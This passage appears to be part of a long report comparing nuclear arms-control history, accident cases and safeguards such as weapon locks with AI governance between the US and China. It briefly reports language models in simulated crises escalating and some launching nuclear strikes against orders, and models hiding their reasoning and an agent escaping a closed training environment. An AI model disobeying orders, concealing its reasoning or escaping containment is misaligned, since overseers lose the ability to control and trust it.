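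These people brought their proposals to governments. Schelling, who had already suggested the hotline, advised the Kennedy administration on accidental war in 1961. The idea of sealed earthquake recorders went from a Pugwash meeting into the Soviet negotiating position within months. But the recorders never became part of a treaty, so getting an idea in front of a government did not guarantee that it would end up in one.

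### Did the experts make agreement possible?

Adler argues that American strategists and scientists supplied the ideas behind early arms control. He calls them an "epistemic community", a network of experts whose knowledge governments accept as relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want adopted.

He argues that because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, leaders couldn't learn from experience and relied on theories. American experts developed a theory that forces vulnerable to attack and missile defences made war more likely. The American government chose it as a basis for negotiation, Soviet officials gradually came to accept it, and the two governments wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

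The Soviet change of mind is the best evidence for this account. American scientists at a 1964 Pugwash meeting in India argued that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced. In 1967 McNamara made the same case to Kosygin, who angrily replied that defence was moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited each country to two small defended areas.

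A sceptic would say that Soviet interests changed and the experts supplied the wording. The Soviet defences around Moscow did not work well. In 1969 the US Senate approved a new American system by a very narrow margin, and the Soviet Union had good reason to avoid a race against better American technology. The sceptic's view fits the 1963 treaty even better. The experts spent five years on how to detect underground tests, and the leaders then left those tests out of the treaty. RAND's own Albert Latter had devised a method for hiding a test, which made a complete ban harder to agree on.

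Interests probably explain the timing of the 1972 treaty, but they don't fully explain its contents. Most people would expect a government to want more protection for its cities, so somebody had to argue that a country could be safer with fewer defences before leaders could see a ban on them as a deal worth making. According to Adler, most senior American officers thought the new theories "odd", because the theories seemed to imply that perhaps the officers shouldn't even aim at Soviet forces.

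Contacts between experts also do little to protect cooperation when politics change. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian cooperation on nuclear security in the 1990s, looks at how scientists and strategists supported joint programmes. Many of those programmes later faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, applied Adler's idea to military AI in 2019 and concluded that organised communities of experts can get arms control started. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, recommends *The emergence of cooperation* and draws a similar lesson. The history gives this view some support, though experts have an obvious reason to favour a theory that credits them with influence.

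AI researchers don't yet fit Adler's definition well. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects should stay vulnerable to sabotage, while Mazarr wants to protect them, so they disagree about what causes instability. But Adler found that the nuclear community was several factions, united mainly against shared opponents. Some scientists who wanted full disarmament backed arms control as a temporary measure. People who want to ban superintelligence and people who only want to slow it down could likewise cooperate on tracking chips.

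### What critics disliked about RAND

RAND depended on the Air Force, which had a large stake in its answers. Its researchers still sometimes told the Air Force things it didn't want to hear, as in the bases study. Relations got much worse once former RAND staff in McNamara's Pentagon started opposing weapons the Air Force wanted. General Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, complained in 1963 about "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defence intellectuals. His anger suggests that the researchers had some independence, though they found it easier to exercise after leaving the Air Force's payroll.

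Secrecy was probably more damaging. Outsiders couldn't check most RAND studies, and RAND's researchers couldn't see all the intelligence either. Ellsberg later recalled that he and most of his colleagues had no clearance for the satellite photographs that disproved the missile gap. They kept working on a danger that a few officials already knew was exaggerated.

A third complaint was false precision. Adler writes that the economists treated strategy in a formal, detached and almost apolitical way, which led some critics to portray them as lesser human beings. A more useful criticism came from inside RAND, where Dalkey admitted in *Games and Simulations* (1964) that early enthusiasm for game theory had died down quickly. Games with interesting military content were too hard to solve, and the most satisfying part of the theory covered only contests in which one side's loss is the other's gain,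 whereas both sides can lose disastrously in a nuclear war.

Dalkey's own model shows how much can depend on one assumption. Two countries at war each divide their weapons between the enemy's forces and its cities. In the simplest version, attacking cities is never worse than attacking forces, so both countries are destroyed. Dalkey then assumes that a government cares more about each further loss as the damage approaches a disastrous level. With that change, the model has a stable solution in which each side aims 37.5 per cent of its weapons at the other's forces and neither suffers a disaster.

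The figure follows from Dalkey's assumptions about a government's preferences rather than from evidence about nuclear war. He said those assumptions were probably a vast oversimplification. RAND's computer could run about 25,000 cases of a fuller version of the model in two minutes, but that didn't make the preferences any more realistic. Dalkey thought that such results were only hypotheses, and that nobody could test them properly because real wars were too rare.

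### Who knows, who pays and who can talk to China

In the 1950s the government held the most important facts about nuclear weapons and could clear RAND's staff to see some of them. Today, companies hold the most important facts about AI.

| Group | What its experts can see | Who pays | Contact with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's AI researchers | Public information and whatever officials or companies share | The US government and private donors | Unofficial |
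| The American and British AI institutes | Some models before release | Taxpayers | Official but limited |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | What each participant knows from their own work | Private donors | Direct but unofficial |
| AI companies' policy teams | Much of what their own company is doing | The companies | Mostly conferences and public statements |

RAND is studying AI partly with methods it used on nuclear war. Its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative runs exercises that imitate a meeting of the president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

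In another exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting lead. Their guesses about this affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis more dangerous. Like the RAND researchers during the missile gap, they had to reason about a threat without knowing how large it was.

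Government institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, have more direct knowledge of AI models because they test some before release. Their staff move between industry and government much as RAND's did. Jade Leung, for example, worked on governance at OpenAI before becoming the British institute's chief technology officer and then the prime minister's AI adviser. But they mainly test and study AI. The United States has no AI equivalent of ACDA, and its treasury secretary led the 2026 talks with China.

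AI companies' policy teams know the most and have the most to gain or lose. The nuclear weapons laboratories were in the same position during the test ban debate. Edward Teller understood bombs far better than most supporters of a ban, but he also helped to run a laboratory that wanted to keep testing them. A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and insiders can have evidence that others lack. Jared Kaplan, for example, used figures that only Anthropic had when he objected to a limit based on perplexity. But outsiders can't tell which figures a company has chosen not to publish.

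Private donors have also become important. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million for work on subjects including AI. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the executive order requiring companies to report their largest training runs. A few donors now have a say in which questions about AI get studied. This doesn't show that the money influenced RAND's advice, and RAND depends less on any one client than it did in 1955.

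The closest thing to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and other scientists from China and the West agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Yuyuan Tantian's outline for the official talks of November 2026 also included escapes and loss of control. The scientists may have influenced it, but by then there had been enough incidents that anyone would have included these subjects.

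Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019. In its account of the talks, Tsinghua CISS warns that governments may increasingly mistake an AI system's failure for a hostile act. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes research ties between the U.S. and China as resilient even while official cooperation broke down, but limited in their effect on policy.

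Western experts have a growing number of Chinese counterparts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, for managing catastrophic AI risks. It also reports that 17 leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. As at Pugwash, Americans can't assume that the organisations they talk to are independent of the state, but those organisations may be able to pass messages to it.

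It is harder to decide what experts can safely tell one another about AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1962 McNaughton publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised launches, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, but some AI safety work can also be used to make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to carry them out. Research on how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. Experts could probably still exchange definitions of an incident and reporting procedures, which are of little use for building a stronger model.

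### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, argued at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research. They think that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before, but that today's diplomats and inspectors can't build the tools for checking military AI without help.

They point to simulated crises in which language models made decisions for governments. All five models in a 2024 study escalated the conflict to some extent, sometimes suddenly. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement in good faith and still not know what the systems advising them would do.

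Fujimoto and Benz also present the case against their view. Openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some scholars think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The treaty banning biological weapons has gone decades without a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves peaceful and military purposes and much of it happens in private companies. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to check.

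The nuclear record supports involving researchers early more than putting them in charge. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 quickly agreed on a monitoring network, but they could do nothing about the Soviet fear of spies. Many leading AI researchers also work for the companies that an agreement would restrict.

### Plans made in advance

Some researchers are preparing for cooperation that governments may not yet want. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) accepts that AGI could make conflict between the United States and China more likely, but argues that it could also give the two countries reasons to cooperate, and that they should lay the foundations now. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies. In November 2026 Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy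 centre, announced a project on AI and nuclear risk in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The project will look for measures that Beijing and different kinds of leader in Washington might accept, some only in the longer term.

Game theory has returned as well. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Each country may race because it fears the other will, even if both would be better off going slowly. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further, arguing that mutual restraint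 is the rational choice for each country.

Dalkey's warning applies to all of these models. He turned mutual destruction into a stable outcome by changing what he assumed governments cared about, and adding shared dangers to a model of a race has a similar effect. The models help identify what leaders would have to believe before they held back, but they can't establish that leaders in Washington or Beijing believe it.

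The hotline shows why preparing early can still be worthwhile. Schelling suggested it four years before the Cuban missile crisis made both governments want it. Ruhl also proposed an AI incident line before Washington and Beijing agreed on one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends, as a further step, regular contact between technical experts inside the two governments, with talks on red lines only after some trust has returned.

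Plans that depend on technical details, like the 2023 threshold for reporting training runs, are much more likely to be out of date by the time governments want them. A list of which officials should call each other, and about what, would need far fewer changes.

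## Was nuclear war avoided by good design or by luck?

The United States and the Soviet Union may have avoided nuclear war because of the measures they took to prevent it, such as protected missiles, the hotline and arms control, or they may simply have been lucky. The absence of war is consistent with both explanations. If it was luck, a government that copies these measures for AI could be copying something that made little difference, or accepting a risk that happened not to end in disaster the first time.

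### What a long peace can prove

There has been only one nuclear age to learn from. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year. The chance of getting through 45 years without one, roughly the length of the Cold War, would still have been about 64 per cent:

0.99^45 ≈ 0.64

Peace was therefore likely even at a level of risk that most people would find intolerable. The table compares this level with others and also covers the whole period from the first Soviet test in 1949 to 2026.

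| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 45 years without war | Chance of 77 years without war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 64% | 46% |
| 5% | 10% | 2% |

Forty-five years without nuclear war is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely would, after those 45 years, still give the 1 per cent figure a 40 per cent chance of being right. The risk also varied over time, and much of it probably fell in a few dangerous weeks.

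If a full nuclear war would leave nobody to study the question, everyone who does study it will look back on a history without such a war, however great the danger was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the absence of nuclear war as evidence. The problem matters less for smaller disasters, because if a bomb had accidentally destroyed one city, many people would have survived to record it.

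American officials have relied on a record without disaster in this way. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents, describes a safety review in the mid-1970s by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of each American bomb. The reviewers could not predict what it would take to set off a weapon in certain kinds of accident, or even show how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, because no weapon had ever gone off by accident.

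### Goldsboro, January 1961

An American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each with the force of millions of tons of TNT. Both were set to "safe". But the breakup pulled out pins that a crew member would normally have had to release, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to an explosion.

The first bomb went through most of that sequence and landed nearly intact. It did not detonate because its arming switch was still set to "safe". The second fell without a working parachute, so its main battery never started. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

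People still disagree about how close this came to an explosion. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later said that one was averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, found that three of the four safety devices on one bomb had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). Jones wrote in 1969 that one simple switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe". But the National Security Archive notes that the switch in the first bomb worked exactly as designed, and that the second bomb was not close to exploding. It adds that the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents.

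Three years earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental explosion negligible, partly because a bomb had "four separate control mechanisms". If each of four devices fails in one accident out of a hundred, independently of the others, all four will fail in one accident out of a hundred million. But a crash can defeat several devices at once. If it always defeats three of them, only the fourth can prevent an explosion, and the chance of one is one in a hundred.

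### A bear and a submarine, October 1962

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a false alarm during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. The alarm also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it sounded the order for fighters with nuclear-armed missiles to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills that week, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights.

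This probably could not have started a war, because the fighters were meant to shoot down bombers over North America and there were none to shoot down. But no one designing a fence alarm would have thought of it as part of the nuclear force.

The submarine B-59 came closer to disaster two days later. It was one of four Soviet submarines near Cuba that each carried one nuclear torpedo. The heat on board was extreme and equipment was breaking down (National Security Archive, 2012). American ships had been dropping small practice depth charges as a signal to surface. On the night of 27 October, B-59 had to surface because its batteries were exhausted.

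Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the bridge and saw searchlights, destroyers cutting across his path and low-flying aircraft firing their guns. He apparently believed that the war had started, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction (2022), he couldn't get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. He saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

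The evidence for the order is second-hand. The men who reported it were not on the bridge, and Savitsky died without giving a public account. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997. He said that the captain had been blinded and could have dived and fired by instinct, but he never mentioned a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He was also angry that a journalist had published the story, so his silence is only weak evidence against it. The Americans did not know about any of this at the time, and a hotline between Kennedy and Khrushchev would not have helped.

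### The case for good design

Someone who thinks deterrence and safeguards worked can point out that something stopped each of these incidents from leading to nuclear war. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) gave the best theoretical defence of this view. He argued that "accidents do not cause war" but decisions do, and that forces able to survive a first strike give a frightened leader time to wait.

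Counting accidents can therefore mislead. Schelling gave the example of keeping armed bombers in the air, which might well cause more crashes than keeping them on the ground but would protect them from a surprise attack. On this view, the crash at Goldsboro was a consequence of a policy that made war less likely.

Engineers also learned from the accidents. A programme to remove the cords that had pulled out the pins was already under way, and investigators urged the Air Force to speed it up. By the end of the decade the United States had a new standard that limited the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million for the whole arsenal. The 1970s review showed that the country was far from being able to tell whether its weapons met that standard.

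B-59 is the hard case for Schelling's argument that survivable forces give governments time to decide. The person about to decide was the submarine's captain, who was exhausted and cut off from Moscow. Both governments had survivable forces, but this gave him no extra time.

### Normal accidents

Sagan started from a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow published in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant accident. Perrow thought that serious accidents are "normal", or unavoidable, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that there is little time to notice a fault and stop it.

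Adding safeguards does not necessarily make a system safer. Each one is another part that can interact with the rest, and people may take more risks because they think it protects them.

A crash in Greenland in January 1968 is one of Sagan's best examples. The United States had a radar station at Thule to warn of Soviet missiles, and a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs circled nearby to report whether an attack had destroyed it. One of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion at the station would have cut American commanders off from both the radar and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would have, so the extra safeguard could have created the false alarm it was meant to prevent. We can't know whether commanders would have waited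 for other evidence. The Pentagon ended the airborne alert flights after this crash.

The rival theory is that "high reliability organisations", such as well-run aircraft carriers, can operate dangerous technology for decades with very few serious accidents. They rely on backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first and a habit of learning from mistakes. Sagan expected nuclear forces to be a favourable test for this theory, but found many more near-accidents than it would predict.

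He also thought that military organisations learn poorly because they have reasons to hide mistakes. The documents on B-59 and on American weapons support him. When the submarine commanders reported to Moscow after the voyage, they left out the incident, so the Soviet navy could not learn from it. The Sandia scientist who studied American weapons safety in 1959 had trouble getting accident data from the armed services.

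Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, thinks this debate has overlooked the people who buy and design the equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines four military cases involving software, including the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by an American warship, and argues that procurement officials and contractors had set the operators up to fail. If that is right, better decisions years earlier could have prevented some accidents that seem unavoidable at the moment of crisis.

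Normal accident theory explains the accidents well, but it can't tell us how often an accident will lead to war. Suppose there were ten serious close calls. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war, the overall chance was about 10 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 65 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. In either case, I would still attribute the outcome on B-59 to luck, because nobody planned for the signalling officer to be on the stairs.

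Good design probably made an accident much less likely to turn into a war, but luck may still have decided what happened that night.

### Locks on the weapons

Around 1960 a group of American officials and scientists inspected nuclear weapons in Europe. In Germany they found a fighter on the runway with an American nuclear weapon on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

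The remedy was a coded lock called a permissive action link, or PAL. The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) notes that it was first called a "Prohibited Action Link" and that the original worry was about America's own allies. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces.

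The armed forces resisted the locks for years. Commanders wanted weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use, and a locked weapon could fail if, for example, the code didn't arrive. Officers accepted the locks partly because they gave them more freedom to spread weapons over many places, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, without losing control of them. Even so, when two NATO allies quarrelled in 1974, the defence secretary discovered that many of the smaller weapons in Europe still had no locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the launch code for American long-range missiles was eight zeros for years, but the Air Force has denied this.

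The first locks were simple three-digit combination locks. Later versions work roughly like this:

- The weapon stays unusable until somebody enters a code, which the crew doesn't have until higher command sends it.
- Too many wrong codes disable the weapon.
- The lock sits deep inside, and an attempt to get round it also disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

Because a lock against misuse may not protect a weapon in a crash, engineers added separate barriers that keep electricity away from the detonators. One opens only when it receives a particular signal from the operator, and another only when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. Each should fail less than once in a thousand accidents, so two together should meet the one-in-a-million standard. This again assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is more reasonable here than it was at Goldsboro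 because the two respond to different things.

### Sharing safety with a rival

The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being locked too. American officials were willing to describe the idea in public, as John McNaughton did in 1962, but kept the design of the locks secret. The design might help someone break a lock, but knowing only that a bomb needs a code would not.

Ding has studied when this kind of help is possible by examining American cooperation, including failed attempts, with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. In Hatz's summary, it depends on how complicated the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Rivals can share a simple safeguard by explaining the idea, but a complicated one requires their engineers to work together closely, which risks exposing sensitive information about each side's weapons.

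The same test is useful for AI. An American company could already tell a Chinese one that two people should approve any change to an agent's monitoring, because this would reveal almost nothing. Helping the Chinese company build a monitor that reads its model's internal activity would require a good deal of trust, because the engineers would probably have to study the model itself.

Ding also considers "Permissive Action Links for AI". The analogy is imperfect because a bomb's lock is built into it, whereas someone who steals a model can copy it and remove a software lock. A lock built into the chips would be harder to remove, but it would also be the kind of complicated technology that rivals find hardest to share.

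### Human control of military AI

Maas applied normal accident theory to military AI in 2019 and concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. The phrase usually means that a person understands what a weapon is doing and can stop it in time. In a complex, tightly coupled system, that person may not understand the problem until it is too late.

Governments have made such promises anyway. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that humans should oversee nuclear decisions, but much less clarity about what this means for the different systems that feed into them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity can make oversight more formal than meaningful. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also think the usual idea of human oversight is inadequate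 in military settings, though partly because it gets in the way of military advantages, and would replace it with a concept built around command.

One recent experiment bears on part of Maas's claim. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compares them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and taken the same test in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

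The cadets were less likely than the civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI. They changed their answers a little over half as often, and were more willing to do so when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested and poorly tested advisers. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

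At least some of it has a simpler explanation, which is that people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, the civilians identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. The cadets were also students answering a survey, with no lives at stake.

Even a perfect result would leave most of Maas's argument intact, because the experiment tested one person with one adviser, whereas normal accidents arise when many parts interact. Training may reduce one source of error, but Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more mistakes of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. People may therefore check a better system less carefully, including when it is wrong.

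Distrusting a computer can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues say that in 1988 an American warship's computer correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the plane down. Ding blames how the software was developed. Both explanations may be right if the system held the correct information but made it hard for a stressed crew to use.

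A rule requiring a human to decide would have been satisfied on that ship, and on B-59 when Savitsky called for the torpedo. On the submarine, it helped that a second officer could see the American signals for himself and had the standing to call the captain back.

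## Is nuclear history the right guide to AI at all?

AI is a very different technology from nuclear weapons, so whatever prevented a nuclear war may not work for AI. Critics of the nuclear comparison prefer other analogies, and they have many to choose from. Klyman and Piliero (2024) mention in *AI and the A-bomb* that researchers at the University of Cambridge have suggested 55 analogies for AI. But the nuclear analogy appears to have become the dominant one, as Gibbons (2026) observes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

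### The critics' case

Much of the critics' case rests on AI being useful for almost everything. Klyman and Piliero point out that a nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing used fuel, the two processes that make bomb material. The United States can therefore share nuclear energy with nearly 50 countries on condition that they don't enrich uranium themselves. AI has no separate dangerous process for a country to give up. A system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

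Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even one old bomb changes how others treat it. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious line that a treaty could forbid countries to cross. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead.

Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Rehman (2025) worries that in a crisis a company might refuse to share technology with its own government, or start a conflict by hacking a foreign rival. Cold War negotiators had a detailed picture of both sides' arsenals, whereas a government today may not know what its own companies have built.

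*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats the ease with which AI spreads as its key difference from nuclear technology, and concludes that governance has to work at "software speed". Hatz notes that early studies comparing AI with nuclear technology looked mainly at the 1940s, while more recent ones looked at the later treaties and agencies. Hatz suggests that the most relevant period of nuclear history may change faster than scholars can study it.

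AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, where everyone could see at once what an atomic bomb did, whereas Rehman expects people to take some time to realise that superintelligence exists. Some senior American officials refused to believe that the first Soviet test had happened even after aircraft detected it in 1949, and governments have no comparable way to detect superintelligence.

The objection that AI has had no Hiroshima is weaker than it looks. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear but didn't settle what to do about it. The Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half after the bombing, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests took 18 years. The lack of a similar event for AI matters mostly because experts still disagree about which dangers to fear.

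The most serious difference is that an AI system might itself act against everyone. Rehman observes that even the doomsday machine feared during the Cold War was a crude object with no will of its own. Nuclear security means controlling people, through locks, chains of command and treaties. AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Deterrence and hotlines work by influencing another government, so they can't directly stop such a system.

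Sabotage could make matters worse. Rehman warns that an enemy who feeds false data to a military AI system might damage the features that keep it under control. But this danger gives rival governments a common interest that nuclear weapons never did, and Rehman thinks they might eventually agree to put some kinds of tampering off limits.

### How the differences have changed

Klyman and Piliero wrote in September 2024. Since then some of the differences have grown.

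| Difference from nuclear weapons | Change by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many civilian uses | Wider | The latest models improved at mathematics, science and hacking together |
| Companies lead | Mixed | Governments test some models before release, but companies have much stronger ones that they haven't released |
| AI changes within months | Wider | By one measure, OpenAI's models began improving about seven times faster in 2026 |
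| No Hiroshima | Slightly narrower | AI agents have broken into real networks, but no incident has shocked the world |
| AI might act against everyone | Wider | Developers have seen models hide their reasoning and an agent escape from a closed training environment |

Private companies may not always lead AI development. Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the American Civil War, and that the US government could use emergency powers to make AI companies support it in a war with China. For now, company heads make some of the most important decisions. Gibbons compares them to the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The harm from releasing a model would come later, when other people misused it, but Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. Members of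 Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide.

Experts moved no closer to agreement in 2026. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Garton Ash (2026) found that people in Silicon Valley expected AI to start improving itself within a couple of years. Elon Musk predicted an age of abundance, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that robots would kill everyone. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others than about AI killing everyone.

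These fears call for different rules. A government that fears losing control of AI would limit what developers build. If it mainly fears oppression, it would limit what users, including its own police and army, can do with AI.

### Hatz's review of 43 studies

The fullest defence of the comparison is Hatz's 2025 review. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports that mentioned both AI and nuclear subjects, then followed up their references. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain and make recommendations. The 43 that did fall into four areas:

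- **Early development of a powerful technology.** The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. He concluded that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project, so developers shouldn't put off safety research in the hope of having a long lead.
- **International security and strategy.** Besides deterrence, this includes a study of the space race, which found that countries also compete for prestige.
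- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model, though most of these works stress its limits.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** One proposal borrows a rule from nuclear power, that an operator must show its risks are below a set level. Another looks at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident but often caps what it has to pay.

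The last of the four areas is the most optimistic, and concerns power stations more than bombs. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj also thinks AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry.

Hatz's main finding is that researchers seldom need the two technologies to be alike, so most objections to the comparison miss the point. Some researchers use nuclear history for its concepts, such as stability, which can describe a new kind of rivalry quite precisely. Others use it as a warning, since it is also useful to know if a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Because serious people once proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, equally bold plans for AI are easier to discuss.

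Hatz's selection of works favours this conclusion. The review excludes works that discuss the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. That makes sense for a survey of lessons, but it also leaves out critics who see little reason to study nuclear cases. The 43 works show that researchers can use nuclear history in several ways, but not that it is a better starting point than another would be.

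### Could the comparison ever be shown wrong?

Hatz can treat nuclear history as a model if AI resembles nuclear weapons and as a warning if it doesn't. Because the comparison is useful either way, it can't fail, and we learn very little from the fact that it has held up.

The warnings often come more from knowledge of AI than from nuclear history. Someone who has never studied the IAEA can see that a model will be hard to contain if they know that it is a file. Bold precedents add options but give no reason to think any particular option is good, and the boldest of them failed.

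The concepts are more useful. Rehman thinks no other body of strategic thought is as rich as nuclear deterrence theory on problems such as escalation. McNamara suggests a less familiar idea from the Cold War, graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). Under GRIT, one power takes a voluntary step to reduce risk and keeps trying to persuade the others to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union might go first, since it is behind in AI and would benefit from a slower race. But the powers leading in AI would lose little by ignoring the EU's step.

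Nobody can refute the comparison between nuclear history and AI as a whole, but particular lessons from it can prove wrong if they are stated clearly enough. The table lists four such lessons.

| Lesson from nuclear history | What would count against it | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals find it easier to agree on ways to talk than on limits | The United States and China agree on limits first | Supports it: they have agreed on an incident channel but no limits on development |
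| A rival will reject a deal that locks in the other side's lead | China accepts a cap that preserves the American lead in chips | None yet |
| A developer lets inspectors in only after a political agreement | Companies open up without one | Partly against: Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside evaluators, though none from a rival country |
| One side's restraint encourages the other's | A developer holds back and its rivals carry on | Partly against: OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models and lost ground, but rivals couldn't confirm the pause |

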